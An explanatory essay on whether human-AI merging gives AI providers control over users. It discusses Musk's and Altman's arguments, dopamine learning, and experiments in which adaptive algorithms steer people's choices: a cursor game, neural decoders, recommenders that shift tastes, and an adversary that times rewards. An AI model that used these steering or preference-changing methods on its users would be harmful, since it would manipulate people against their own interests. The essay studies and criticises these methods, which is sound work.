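# Do commercial incentives make human-AI merging a way to control people?

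## The argument that the owner of the AI layer trains the person

Human-AI merging is the proposal that people should couple themselves to artificial intelligence so closely that person and system act as one. This could happen through a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity, stimulates the brain, or does both. It could also happen without surgery, through constant use of phones and chatbots. The best-known advocates are Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Both men present merging as humanity's defence if machines become more intelligent than people.

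An AI system learns by adjusting itself to raise or lower some quantity, called its objective. In a commercial product, the provider usually chooses that objective. The objection is that if the AI half of a merged pair keeps learning toward a company's objective, and the human half keeps learning from what the AI half supplies, the company may end up training the person.

### The case for merging

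Musk's version depends on a layered model of the brain. Furness (2016), in *Elon Musk thinks we should insert ‘neural laces’ into our brains*, reported his remarks at that year's Code Conference, where he proposed adding a digital layer above the limbic system (deep brain structures involved in emotion and drives) and the cortex (the outer sheet, which does much of the planning and reasoning). He argued that this layer could work in symbiosis with both, as the cortex already does with the limbic system. He later called it the tertiary layer. In remarks from 2018 that organism.earth collects, he said the cortex mostly serves the limbic system. In 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he said that the limbic system supplies the will, the cortex works out how to satisfy it, and phones and laptops add computing power for the same purpose. On this view, a benign AI might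 simply be trying to make the human limbic system happy.

Musk says speed is the obstacle to merging. Fortune (2017) quoted him in Dubai as saying that a merger is mostly a matter of bandwidth, particularly how fast a person can output information. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is convinced we need to become machines* (2017) reported his claim that a fast interface would help with the "control problem", the difficulty of keeping a more capable machine doing what people want. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a person averages less than one bit per second over a whole day, so a human would be about as responsive as a tree to a machine communicating at terabits per second.

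Tim Urban developed these remarks into a full argument in his 2017 Wait But Why essay *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future (G-Rated Version)*, which draws on interviews with Musk. He argues that if people and AI communicate slowly, they will be weakly integrated and the AI will remain separate. A separate system far more intelligent than people may have goals contrary to theirs. With a fast enough link, the AI would stop being separate, and its contributions would feel like one's own thoughts, in the way that hunger feels like "I'm hungry" and not like a report from the limbic system.

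Musk also makes a political argument that bears directly on the objection. In a television interview described in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said Neuralink's long-term aim was to democratise intelligence so that governments and large corporations would not monopolise it in purely digital form. Wait But Why quotes him imagining billions of human-AI pairs who decide the future collectively. The reasoning is that if everyone has superpowers, no single superman can dominate, and humanity's future will be the sum of what billions of people want.

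Sam Altman made a looser case in *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post. He thought the merge had already begun with phones, social media feeds and search engines, and could proceed through electrodes or through people becoming close friends with a chatbot. He called it probably the best available outcome, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, while a single team might not. Both men have since returned to the theme. TechRadar quoted Altman's view in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", although The Nation (2026) contrasted his newer language about tools that "augment and elevate people" with the older post. Musk said in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) that he expected humans no longer to be in control in ten years. Ashlee Vance's *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine feature on Neuralink's first implant recipient, treats the word as current Silicon Valley vocabulary.

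Explanations of how merging would keep people in control remain vague. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav looked for a public explanation of what merging means and found none. Most proposals, niplav argues, would only make interaction faster. If an implant makes a person twice as good at supervising an AI, the gain disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. Urban put a similar worry to Musk, who conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but insisted that it was the right direction. After this analysis, niplav valued brain-computer interface research about 50% more than before, but still ranked it below other safety work.

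### How dopamine trains behaviour

Much of the research on how drives affect behaviour concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release. The leading hypothesis is that these neurons signal a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a person receives and the reward the person expected. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe this hypothesis as one of the most influential ideas in neuroscience, though not without controversy.

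*Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* gives the error in a form that comes from machine learning:

$$\delta(t) = r(t) + \gamma V(t+1) - V(t)$$

Here *r(t)* is the current reward, *V(t)* is the future reward expected now, and *V(t+1)* is the future reward expected one step later. The discount factor *γ*, between zero and one, gives less weight to later rewards. The formula adds the discounted expected value to the reward, then subtracts the previous expected value.

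Suppose a phone chimes and a friendly message follows, worth 10 arbitrary units, with *γ* at 0.9. The first time, the person expects nothing, so reading the message produces an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. If the expectation moves a tenth of the way toward the true value each time, it rises to 1, then to 1.9, and eventually settles near 10. The same message then produces an error of 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The chime still comes without warning, but it now signals a valuable message, so it produces an error of 0 + (0.9 × 10) − 0 = 9, and the excitement has moved from the message to the chime. A dull message worth 2, which would have been a small pleasure on the first day, now produces an error of 2 + 0 − 10 = −8.

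Recordings of dopamine neurons fit this pattern. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, the neurons fire more when a reward is better than predicted, do not respond when it is fully predicted, and fire little or not at all when it is worse. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* describes experiments in which arbitrary patterns on a monitor came before drops of juice. With training, the response moved from the juice to the earliest pattern that predicted it. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* reports that when a reward is delayed, firing dips at the time it was due and bursts when it arrives.

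The effect of this signal is less settled. *Putting desire on a budget* sets out two views. On the learning view, dopamine alters connections between the cortex and the striatum, a region that helps select actions, so that the animal learns which actions are worth repeating. On the motivational view, dopamine changes how strongly values already learned drive current behaviour. The paper combines the two. On either view, somebody who controls the size, timing and predictability of a person's rewards can influence that person's behaviour without using electrodes.

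Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, separate "wanting", the pull toward a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. On their theory, the mesolimbic dopamine system, which runs from the midbrain to the striatum and other limbic areas, drives only wanting, so dopamine's popular name, "the pleasure chemical", is wrong. In vulnerable people, drugs can sensitise that system for a long time, so that they want the drug more without enjoying it more. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes what happened when researchers reduced dopamine's effects by blocking people's dopamine receptors or lowering dopamine release through diet. They reported less desire for more food or drugs, but rated the pleasure no lower.

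That review also describes the split between wanting and liking as unusual and often involving artificial interference with dopamine, so not every habit-forming app necessarily causes it. Robinson and Berridge do discuss behavioural addictions as a potential case. Still, the distinction undermines any simple promise to keep the limbic system happy. Gizmodo reported Musk's claim that AI is "a de facto neurotransmitter tonnage maximizer" and took him to mean that successful AI will favour what feels good or extends life. But dopamine is a neurotransmitter, and a system that raised it could increase a person's craving, and so their use of the system, without increasing their enjoyment.

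### Where the analogy breaks

Neuroscientists reject the strict layered model, in which evolution stacked a thinking brain on an emotional brain on a reptilian one. The regions develop and work together, with signals passing in both directions. The estimate of expected value, *V*, in the equation above may depend largely on the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes, so part of the cortex that supposedly serves the emotional brain would help determine what is worth wanting. Lex Fridman pressed Musk on a related point, that people also want to relieve suffering in the world, and Musk accepted that some goals are "fairly cerebral".

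Even if Musk is right about the brain's layers, his comparison of the AI layer to the cortex fails because the two learn from different signals. The cortex learns from signals that arise in its own body. When a plan leads to food or injury, that body is fed or hurt, and its dopamine neurons register the result. The AI layer learns from a signal that a company defines. Merging does not itself expose the company to the user's hunger or injuries, so the signal includes the user's satisfaction only if the company measures it and gives it weight.

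Advocates can fairly reply that the body's own signals are not a reliable guide. Wait But Why gives the example of someone eating a ninth sweet in a row because the limbic system evolved for a world in which food might not turn up for days. An interface could help that person resist, for instance by turning down sugar cravings on request. An outside signal can therefore support what the person endorses when the body's signals work against it. The two kinds of signal still differ in who can revise them and why, because an interface's owner could change its signals within a week to increase sales, while the taste for sugar came from natural selection and can't be revised that way.

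### The objection as five premises

With the disanalogy in view, the argument runs as follows.

1. Both parties learn. The person adapts to the AI layer, and the layer adapts to the person.
2. When two learners adapt to each other, the better-placed optimiser tends to shape the other.
3. The provider owns the layer's objective, meaning that it can set or change what the layer learns to achieve.
4. The provider earns money from behaviour that the person might not endorse.
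5. Merging strengthens the coupling and raises the exit cost, which is what a person loses by leaving or switching.

If all five hold, merging tends to make the direction of training run from the company to the person.

Advocates of merging make much of this argument themselves. Altman wrote that people and algorithms were already in a phase of "co-evolution", each changing the other, which is the argument's first premise. He also wrote that the algorithms optimise for what their creators tell them to, and that he found them very hard to resist. Musk warned Axios about propaganda that an AI refines within milliseconds based on how people respond. These statements show that the worry does not come only from outsiders, but a founder's admission and a forecast are little evidence of anything more.

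The second premise is the most important and the least obvious. "Better placed" can mean having more data, updating faster, or controlling what the other party sees. A provider that learns from millions of users while each user learns from one product seems to have all three advantages. But the person has advantages too, such as being able to walk away, and it would take game-theoretic experiments to tell whether the machine side comes out ahead. The strength of the fourth premise depends on the business, because a company that charges for finished work has different incentives from one that sells attention.

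On the fifth point, the cases for and against merging both describe higher bandwidth. A connection that lets a person instruct the machine faster can also let the machine measure the person faster and, if the device stimulates the brain, act on the person faster. niplav points out that people have long practice in resisting manipulation through speech, but nothing prepared the brain for adversarial input at the level of neurons. A chatbot's user can at least remember where a suggestion came from, whereas Urban's merged person feels that the idea is their own ("I got it") and has lost that cue. Leaving would also mean giving up something that feels like part of one's mind. Urban worries that a hacker might change what a person wants without the person noticing, but the provider already has the access that a hacker would need to break in to get.

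This challenges Musk's political claim. Even if billions of people use AI, a handful of firms could still decide what it optimises for. A future that reflects the sum of human will is attractive if people's wills are their own, but if the AI layer has been shaping them, that future partly reflects whatever the layer's owners chose to optimise.

### Serving, exploiting and changing a drive

"Making the limbic system happy" can mean that an AI system serves a drive, exploits it or changes it. A person who feels lonely in the evenings might talk to an AI companion. The companion *serves* the drive if it satisfies the want in a way the person would endorse, for example through a conversation that helps or that ends with a plan to see a friend. It *exploits* the drive if it leaves the want as it was and uses it to obtain something else, for example by breaking off at an interesting moment so that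 the person sends another twenty messages. It *changes* the drive if it alters the want itself, so that after some months the person would rather talk to the companion than to friends. Changing a drive is not necessarily sinister, because the person may want the change, as when someone asks an implant to dull a craving for sugar.

Teachers and friends change what people want all the time, so influence alone is not control. A usable test for control is to suppose that the owner's objective changes while the person and the system's abilities stay the same. If what the person does or wants would change as a result, the owner has at least influence. If it would change in a way that goes against what the person would endorse, the owner has control to that extent. If nothing would change, the owner's objective gives it neither influence nor control, however much the owner earns.

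A provider could train an assistant either to finish the user's task or to lengthen the session. A woman who said in the morning that she wanted more sleep might go to bed at eleven after using the first version, but still be typing at half past twelve with the second. The provider would then have control over a small matter in her life, even if nobody there meant her harm or knew her bedtime.

A system that changes what people want may also change how they judge that change, so asking satisfied users is not enough. Better evidence would combine what people said they wanted beforehand with what they say after learning the system's objective and spending some time away from it. If the two answers conflict, the test is inconclusive. The same conflict can arise without AI, since someone who takes up a religion may be glad of a change they would have refused before.

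The test can be applied to a prediction by Musk. Futurism reported a post in which he said that AI would "one-shot" the human limbic system, slang for overwhelming it all at once, but would still raise the birth rate, adding "we’re gonna program it that way". The post is not evidence that his AI company, xAI, has trained any model to raise the birth rate. If xAI did, and users had more children as a result, the answer to the first part of the test would be yes. The answer to the second part would depend on whether those parents, told of the objective, still thought the decision had been theirs.

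## What decides who shapes whom when a person and a machine both learn

The objection's second premise is that the better-placed of two learners tends to shape the other. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that affect one another, is one way to test this. When a person and a machine each adjust to what the other does, they form a coupled system, which researchers can treat as a game where each side minimizes some quantity. For the person, that quantity might be effort or discomfort. For the machine, it is the objective, so whoever owns the objective decides what the machine minimizes.

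Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, built such a game and had people play it against three learning algorithms. *Scientific Reports* published the study in 2025. The game is small enough to solve by hand, and the solutions show why the algorithms affected players so differently.

### The game and the places where it can settle

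The person chooses a number, *h*, by moving a cursor left or right. The machine chooses a number, *m*, which the person can't see. A bar on the screen shows the person's current cost, and the person's only instruction is to keep the bar as small as possible. The person's cost is

$$c_H(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

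and the machine's cost is

$$c_M(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 - hm + h^2$$

The person's cost falls to zero if *h* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.7, while the machine's falls to zero only if both numbers are zero. Their goals therefore differ, but they aren't completely opposed, because some outcomes are better for both sides than others.

At a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side can lower its cost by changing its own number while the other number stays fixed. We can find it by working out each side's best reply. For a fixed *m*, the person's cost is lowest where its slope with respect to *h* is zero, which means *h* − *m*/3 + 2/15 = 0, or *h* = *m*/3 − 2/15. For a fixed *h*, the same step gives *m* = *h* for the machine. Both equations hold only when *h* and *m* are −0.2.

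A *Stackelberg equilibrium* arises when one side, the leader, chooses its number while anticipating how the other side, the follower, will reply. Suppose the person leads and the machine always replies with *m* = *h*. The person no longer faces a fixed *m*, because every movement of the cursor drags *m* along with it. Putting *h* in place of *m* in the person's cost gives

$$c_H(h,h) = \tfrac{2}{5}h^2 - \tfrac{4}{25}h + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

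This is lowest where (4/5)*h* = 4/25, so the person moves to 0.2 and the machine follows.

In a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to a rule instead of a number. Game theorists call such a rule a policy. An employer who sets a commission rate does something similar: the salesperson is free to decide how much to sell, but the employer has already decided what each choice will earn. Suppose the machine's rule is *m* = *Lh*, where *L* is a slope that the machine can adjust. Substituting this into the person's cost and minimising it gives the person's best reply:

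$$h = \frac{22L - 10}{35L^2 - 50L + 75}$$

The machine's cost is lowest when *h* is zero. That happens when 22*L* = 10, so the machine should set *L* to 5/11, or about 0.45. The person's cost is then roughly 0.096 + 0.397*h*². Any move of the cursor away from zero makes the bar grow, so the person stays there.

There is one more possibility. If each side correctly predicts how the other reacts and chooses its best policy given that prediction, the game can settle at what economists call a *consistent conjectural variations equilibrium*. Entering all four positions into the cost functions gives these results:

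| Where the game settles | *h* | *m* | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Reverse Stackelberg, machine leading | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### Three algorithms and what people did

Chasnov and colleagues recruited participants in 2020 through Prolific, a website for online studies, and paid them $2 for 10 to 14 minutes. Each of the three experiments used a different group of 20 people. The screen and the instruction stayed the same, but the machine's algorithm changed from one experiment to the next. The first experiment had 14 trials of 40 seconds, and the other two had 20 trials of 20 seconds. The software sometimes swapped left and right between trials to stop people memorising good positions.

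One algorithm followed the person, adjusting *m* as they moved the cursor. It used gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the cost. The researchers tried seven speeds. At the slowest, *m* stayed fixed at −0.2, and people settled near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest, *m* matched the cursor almost immediately, and people settled near 0.2, the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person leading. In theory, moving from the Nash to the Stackelberg equilibrium cuts the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.080 and leaves the machine's cost unchanged.

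A faster machine helped the person because a machine that copies the cursor at once is completely predictable. When someone tries a new position, the bar already includes the machine's reply, so the person can find the best position by trial and error without knowing that a machine is involved. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in games where one or both sides controlled two numbers, with 30 people playing each version. As the machine sped up, people's costs fell, while the machine's cost stayed roughly constant.

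Another algorithm predicted how the person would react. It ran trials in pairs, shifting its rule by a constant in one trial of each pair, and measured how far the cursor moved for each unit of change in *m*. It then chose the rule that would be best for the machine if people kept reacting that way. After ten rounds, people were better off than when the machine only followed, and the machine was worse off. The slopes of both sides' policies matched the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, although the positions people reached differed from the predicted ones by a statistically significant amount. The prediction didn't help the machine because each new rule changed the reactions it was based on.

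The algorithm that did steer people had no model of them. It started with *L* at 1, where the machine copies the cursor. It then ran pairs of 20-second trials with slightly different values of *L* and moved *L* toward the value that gave the machine a lower cost. For example, with *L* at 1, the person's best reply is 0.2 and the machine's cost is 0.020. With *L* at 0.9, the best reply drops to about 0.168 and the cost to about 0.014, so the algorithm lowers *L* and runs another pair. Over ten rounds, this brought people from about 0.2 to close to zero, the machine's optimum.

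The participants were still keeping the bar about as small as the machine's rule allowed, so they hadn't become careless or irrational. None of the few who left optional comments mentioned being steered. One wrote that the task was easy and "just required focus". But the researchers didn't ask about steering, so we can't tell from the comments whether anyone suspected it.

The evidence that people moved toward the machine's optimum is stronger than the evidence that they fully reached it. Their final positions were clearly different from 0.2. They weren't significantly different from zero, but the P value was 0.07, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and a small sample can miss a real difference. *L* also stopped measurably short of 5/11. The t-statistics that Chasnov and colleagues list for this experiment are consistently three times the effect sizes, which is consistent with about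 ten observations, so these tests may have used a smaller sample than the reported 20.

Variations of the experiment make the main result more convincing. The machine still brought people to its optimum when it started with a fixed *m* instead of copying the cursor, and when the researchers replaced both cost functions with differently shaped ones. In another variation, with 18 people, the researchers gave the machine nine different optima in turn, and people's positions moved toward each of them. This comes close to a direct test of an owner's influence, because the researchers changed the machine's objective while keeping the people's goal and the machine's abilities the same.

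### Why speed matters less than what the machine optimises

Which learner shapes the other therefore depends on which one optimises over the other's response, so the premise that the better-placed learner does the shaping is too vague. In the first experiment, the machine had a large speed advantage, but the person led. In the second, the machine had a good estimate of people's reactions, and the person gained again. The machine took control only when it chose its rule according to how people's responses to that rule affected its performance on its objective.

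This matters for Musk's argument about bandwidth because a faster connection alone neither protects the person nor puts the company in charge. It lets the person lead the AI layer more precisely if the layer only follows, but lets the layer run more comparisons in a day if it adjusts its own policy to change what the person does.

The steering algorithm also needed only its own objective and observations of the cursor. It didn't need information about what the person was trying to achieve. A company does much the same thing when it shows two versions of a feature to different users and keeps the one that earns more. Nobody at the company has to understand why users responded as they did, or intend to manipulate them.

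Machines can also estimate a person's goals directly. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026) describes a controller that inferred how much weight each of ten people placed on following a target. The estimate levelled off within about 15 seconds while they were trying and fell rapidly when they stopped. An assistive device can use such an estimate to help only where someone wants it, but a device with a different objective could use it to predict how much the person will resist.

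Under these cost functions, the machine can steer the person only because its actions make things easier or harder for them. If the person's cost didn't depend on *m*, the best cursor position would be −2/15, or about −0.13, whatever rule the machine adopted. A merged AI layer would affect far more of a person's life than a separate tool does, so it would give whoever sets its policy more ways to steer that person.

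The ability to leave limits that power. If participants could have switched to another task at a cost of 0.090, they would have left before *L* reached 5/11, where staying would have cost them 0.096. To keep them, the machine would have had to hold *L* at about 0.78 or above. People would then have settled near 0.125, and the machine's cost would have been about 0.008 instead of zero. If leaving cost more, the machine could move *L* closer to 5/11. This is only a calculation from the published functions, and the researchers did not test it, but it shows how the objection's fifth premise, about exit costs, strengthens the second.

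Steering left people better off than a machine that never moved, but worse off than one that followed quickly. Their loss was 0.096 at the machine's optimum, compared with 0.144 for the unresponsive machine and 0.080 for the quick follower. Someone who had used only the unresponsive machine would have been happy with the upgrade. An AI product can likewise improve on what people had before and still leave them worse off than the same technology would with a different objective.

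### A muscle interface that learns along with its user

The same mathematics can help a machine and a person cooperate. A neural interface uses a decoder, an algorithm that turns signals from the body or brain into commands. Engineers have long known that users adjust to the decoder while it adjusts to them. *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (Merel, Fox and colleagues, 2013) models the user and decoder as two agents. In its simulations, a decoder could improve this mutual adjustment by taking the user's learning into account. In that setting, the decoder anticipates the person's response to help them do what they are already trying to do.

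*Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, by Madduri, Yamagami and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), tested a game model of this kind on 14 people. The participants used their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. Electrodes on the skin picked up the muscle activity, and a decoder converted it into the cursor's velocity. According to an article by the telecoms company Orange, the interface had 64 electrodes and the decoder updated itself every 20 seconds. In the model, the person tries to follow the target with as little effort as possible, and the decoder adjusts its settings to reduce the error, while keeping those adjustments small.

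The researchers first varied how quickly the decoder learned. With a fast decoder, Orange reports, people followed the target less well and changed their muscle strategy less than with a slow one. The article's explanation is that the decoder was changing faster than users could keep up with. So speeding up the machine interfered with the person's learning rather than making the machine better at training them.

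This is consistent with the cursor game, in which people did better against a faster machine, because the two machines were changing different things. The fast machine in the game changed its number quickly but kept the same rule, *m* = *h*, so people had something stable to learn. The fast decoder kept changing the rule that connected muscles to movement. A chatbot that answers instantly is like the fast machine in the cursor game, whereas one whose behaviour changes with every update is more like the fast decoder.

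The researchers also varied how heavily the decoder's cost function penalized what they call its "effort". Madduri (2024) reports in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, the doctoral thesis behind the study, that this changed users' effort but not how well they followed the target. The game model had predicted that the learning rate would affect whether user and decoder converged on an equilibrium, and that the penalty would affect where that equilibrium lay.

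The penalty result matters more for the question of control. When a designer changed a term in the machine's objective, people used their muscles differently. The change didn't show in their scores, so a user who judged the interface by its performance would have had no reason to notice it. This meets the condition for influence, but it doesn't show control in the stronger sense, because there is no sign that the participants would have objected, and some settings might have saved them effort.

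The study's purpose was cooperative. In *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, published by the University of Washington, Gillam (2026) describes a game in which user and interface learn from each other to improve performance. Sam Burden, a senior author who also worked on the cursor experiments, gave the example of a rehabilitation interface that could draw out a movement a therapist would find hard to explain in words. A stroke patient might well choose a machine because it could shape their behaviour in this way.

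Gillam also reports that Meta Reality Labs Research and the US National Science Foundation paid for the work, and that Amy Orsborn, the other senior author, is a scientific adviser to Meta Reality Labs. Meta already has a wristband that reads muscle signals, so it has obvious reasons to want a decoder that works well for many different people. Nothing in the study suggests that Meta plans to steer customers against their interests. But the method works for whatever objective the designer chooses, so protection for users has to come from that choice and from whoever can check it.

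### How far the results reach

The cursor experiments isolate a mechanism that would be hard to see in a commercial product, but they leave out most of what makes real choices difficult. Participants played for a few minutes with nothing important at stake. They controlled a single number, couldn't see what the machine was doing and couldn't ask other people about it. In everyday life, people can discuss a product with others, read about it or stop using it. They also use it for years, which gives the machine far more than ten rounds to adjust its policy.

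More importantly, the researchers gave every participant the same goal, a small bar, and that goal never changed. The machine changed what people did by changing the consequences of their actions, but it didn't give them a new goal. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by the system meant to serve those wants. The muscle study has the same limitation, since its participants were trying to follow the target throughout.

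Fixed goals make the result easier to interpret, however. Because the participants' goals never changed, we can say precisely how much worse they did by those goals when the machine began to steer. If the machine could also have changed their goals, for example through well-timed rewards, they might have seemed to do well at the end only because they had learned to want what the machine supplied.

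### Whether a person can regain the advantage

Chasnov and colleagues suggest that a person could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning at the same level, which means considering how the machine chooses its policy. The machine could then reason one level higher, and in theory this could go on forever. The researchers saw no such escalation, perhaps because both the people and the machines had limited computing power.

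Discovering the machine's rule alone wouldn't help. If *L* is fixed at 5/11, the best reply is still zero, and a person who knows this can do no better than one who finds it by trial and error. To gain anything, the person has to influence how the machine changes *L*, which means sometimes refusing to make the best reply.

Suppose the machine is comparing *L* = 1 with *L* = 0.9. The person's best reply to 0.9 is about 0.168, which gives them a cost of 0.085. If they move to 0.25 instead, their cost rises only slightly, to 0.088, but the machine's cost at 0.9 rises from 0.014 to 0.032. That is higher than its cost of 0.020 when *L* is 1, so the machine raises *L* again. The person has trained the machine by accepting a slightly bigger bar for 20 seconds.

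This strategy depends on the person realising that the machine is learning from them, recognising which of its changes to discourage and doing so consistently. People have some ability to do this. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (2025) describes work by Brockbank and colleagues in which people learned to exploit some of the regular patterns in how computer opponents played, but usually only after tens of rounds. The steering machine in the cursor game changed its rule after every pair of trials and finished within 20. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) found that people's ability to reason about what others will do depends heavily on how complex the game is. A commercial AI system is a much more complicated opponent than either of these games provides.

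Giving people more information can leave them worse off if it is the wrong kind. In one version of their game, Isa and colleagues showed people a shaded map of the costs at nearby cursor positions. The map moved people back toward the Nash equilibrium, where their costs were higher, because it showed what each position would cost if the machine stayed still, and the machine was moving too.

The original cursor game shows how such a map could mislead. Suppose someone is at 0.2, where their cost is 0.080, and the machine copies their cursor. A map that holds *m* at 0.2 would show a cost of only about 0.051 at position 0.05. But once the person moves there, the machine follows and the cost becomes 0.089. Someone who ignored the map and judged positions by their cost after the machine had responded would have stayed at 0.2. A dashboard that shows people their own screen time or mood could mislead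 them in a similar way if it leaves out how the system will react when they change their behaviour.

Resisting is harder still when a machine learns from many people at once. In the cursor game, the machine's only evidence was the participant's response, so one stubborn person could have changed its policy. If a provider trains a shared system on millions of users, one person's refusal hardly affects the average, yet that person bears all the drawbacks of refusing. To change the policy, users would have to act together, or the system would have to learn from each user separately. Separate learning would give each person more influence over the machine, but it would also let the machine tailor its policy to that person's reactions.

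The person would gain much more from setting the rule. If the participant in the cursor game could choose *L*, the best choice would be 7. The cursor would settle at 0.1 and the machine at 0.7, and the person's cost would be zero. The machine's cost would rise to 0.185, more than nine times its cost when it only followed, so an owner who cared about that cost would have a reason not to let the user choose *L*.

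## How rewards and content can change a person's choices and wants

The machine in the cursor game could change what people did, but not what they wanted. Commercial systems are not limited in this way. A system that learns only to raise a metric may also change a person's tastes, because different tastes sometimes raise it.

Take a video app that can recommend item A, a bicycle repair film, or item B, a clip of strangers arguing. Its user is a keen cyclist who mildly prefers A. Item A yields 1 unit of viewing now and 1 unit later. Item B yields only 0.8 now, but it gives him a taste for arguments, so it yields 1.5 later. If the app gives later viewing a weight of *w*, the totals are

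$$A = 1 + w \qquad\qquad B = 0.8 + 1.5w$$

B has the higher total when 0.5*w* is greater than 0.2, or *w* is above 0.4. An app that counts only the present picks A, while an app with a weight of 0.9 picks B, by 2.15 to 1.90. The threshold drops if the new taste lasts. If it lasts forever and each period is discounted by the same factor relative to the one before, the app picks B at any factor above 2/7, or about 0.29.

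This sum has no term for changing the cyclist. The app needs only records showing that people who watched B early went on to watch more. His ratings may not reveal the problem either. Suppose the numbers also measure his enjoyment, and that with his old taste he would have valued the later arguments at 0.8, like the first one. By his old taste, B is worth 1.6 in total and A is worth 2. But he rates each video by his taste at the time, so his ratings for B add up to 2.3.

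### Why looking ahead can reward influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematical form. The usual model of a learning system assumes a fixed reward function, a rule that gives each action a score. They let the rule depend on the person's "cognitive state", written *θ*, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they let the system's actions alter that state. A system that scores each step by what the person wants at that step then maximises

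$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the system's action, and *H* is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) come close to this formula because they usually score each step by its clicks or other engagement.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the first one, which loses the system 100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one earns 100. The system breaks even after the second and is ahead after the third, so converting Bob is the best strategy whenever the system counts points over more than two steps. Bob would originally have wanted the system never to do this, but once converted he wants it to continue.

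Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible sets of wants and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If the system can get a higher long-run average reward after the switch than without it, every optimal strategy over a long enough horizon involves influencing the person.

One proposed remedy is to make the system myopic, so that it counts only immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues argued for this in 2020, according to Carroll and colleagues. It would protect the cyclist, but a myopic system would still promote clickbait, which gets a click now and erodes the user's trust later. A longer horizon would discourage clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Each version of an app might choose videos by predicting only the next click, but if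 the owner tests several versions and keeps the one with the most users after three months, the app is still being selected for longer-term results.

These results concern what an objective rewards. They don't show that any recommender in use has found such a strategy, and real tastes may be harder to change than Bob's. Experiments with people can test at least part of this.

### An algorithm that learned when to pay people

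Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained algorithms to steer people's choices by timing rewards. In their first task, participants repeatedly chose between a left and a right square. A smiley face meant that the choice had earned a one-cent reward on top of their 40-cent fee, and a sad face meant that it hadn't. Before each choice, an algorithm called the adversary set whether each square would earn a reward. It was trained to get people to choose one particular square, the target.

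The adversary could easily have steered people to the target square by rewarding only that choice, so the researchers made it assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the task. Training the adversary took far too many rounds to do directly with people. The researchers therefore first trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past events forward, to predict the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then trained the adversary against this network. When 157 new people played against the adversary, the network tracked each person's choices and passed its summary to the adversary.

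The new players chose the target on 70% of trials on average, although one might naively expect 50% from equal numbers of rewards. The network itself chose the target on 76.4% of trials against the adversary.

It could do this because a reward counted toward the 25 even if nobody collected it, and a reward the player never saw produced no reward prediction error to learn from. If a player has a 90% chance of choosing the target, ten rewards on the other square will produce about one smiley face. If the player is choosing at random, the same ten will produce about five. In simulations, the adversary put rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was likely to miss them. It often began with a run of rewards for the target and then thinned them out, since occasional rewards were enough to keep the player there. When the player strayed,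 it briefly rewarded the target more. One simulated player tended to go back to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing, so the adversary placed the other square's reward on the next trial.

This adversary depended on a good model of its opponent, unlike the steering machine in the cursor game. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm, and it achieved only 58.1% in a simulation against the network that imitated people. Data about how people actually choose therefore helped the adversary considerably, and a large provider has plenty of such data.

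People wanted smiley faces throughout the two-square task, and the adversary exploited that drive to get them to click a particular square. The researchers did not test whether players still favoured the square afterwards. The steering also may not have left players worse off, since anyone who clicked the same square every time would have collected exactly 25 rewards, whichever square it was. The result is clear evidence of influence but weak evidence of control in the stronger sense, because players had little reason to care which square they chose.

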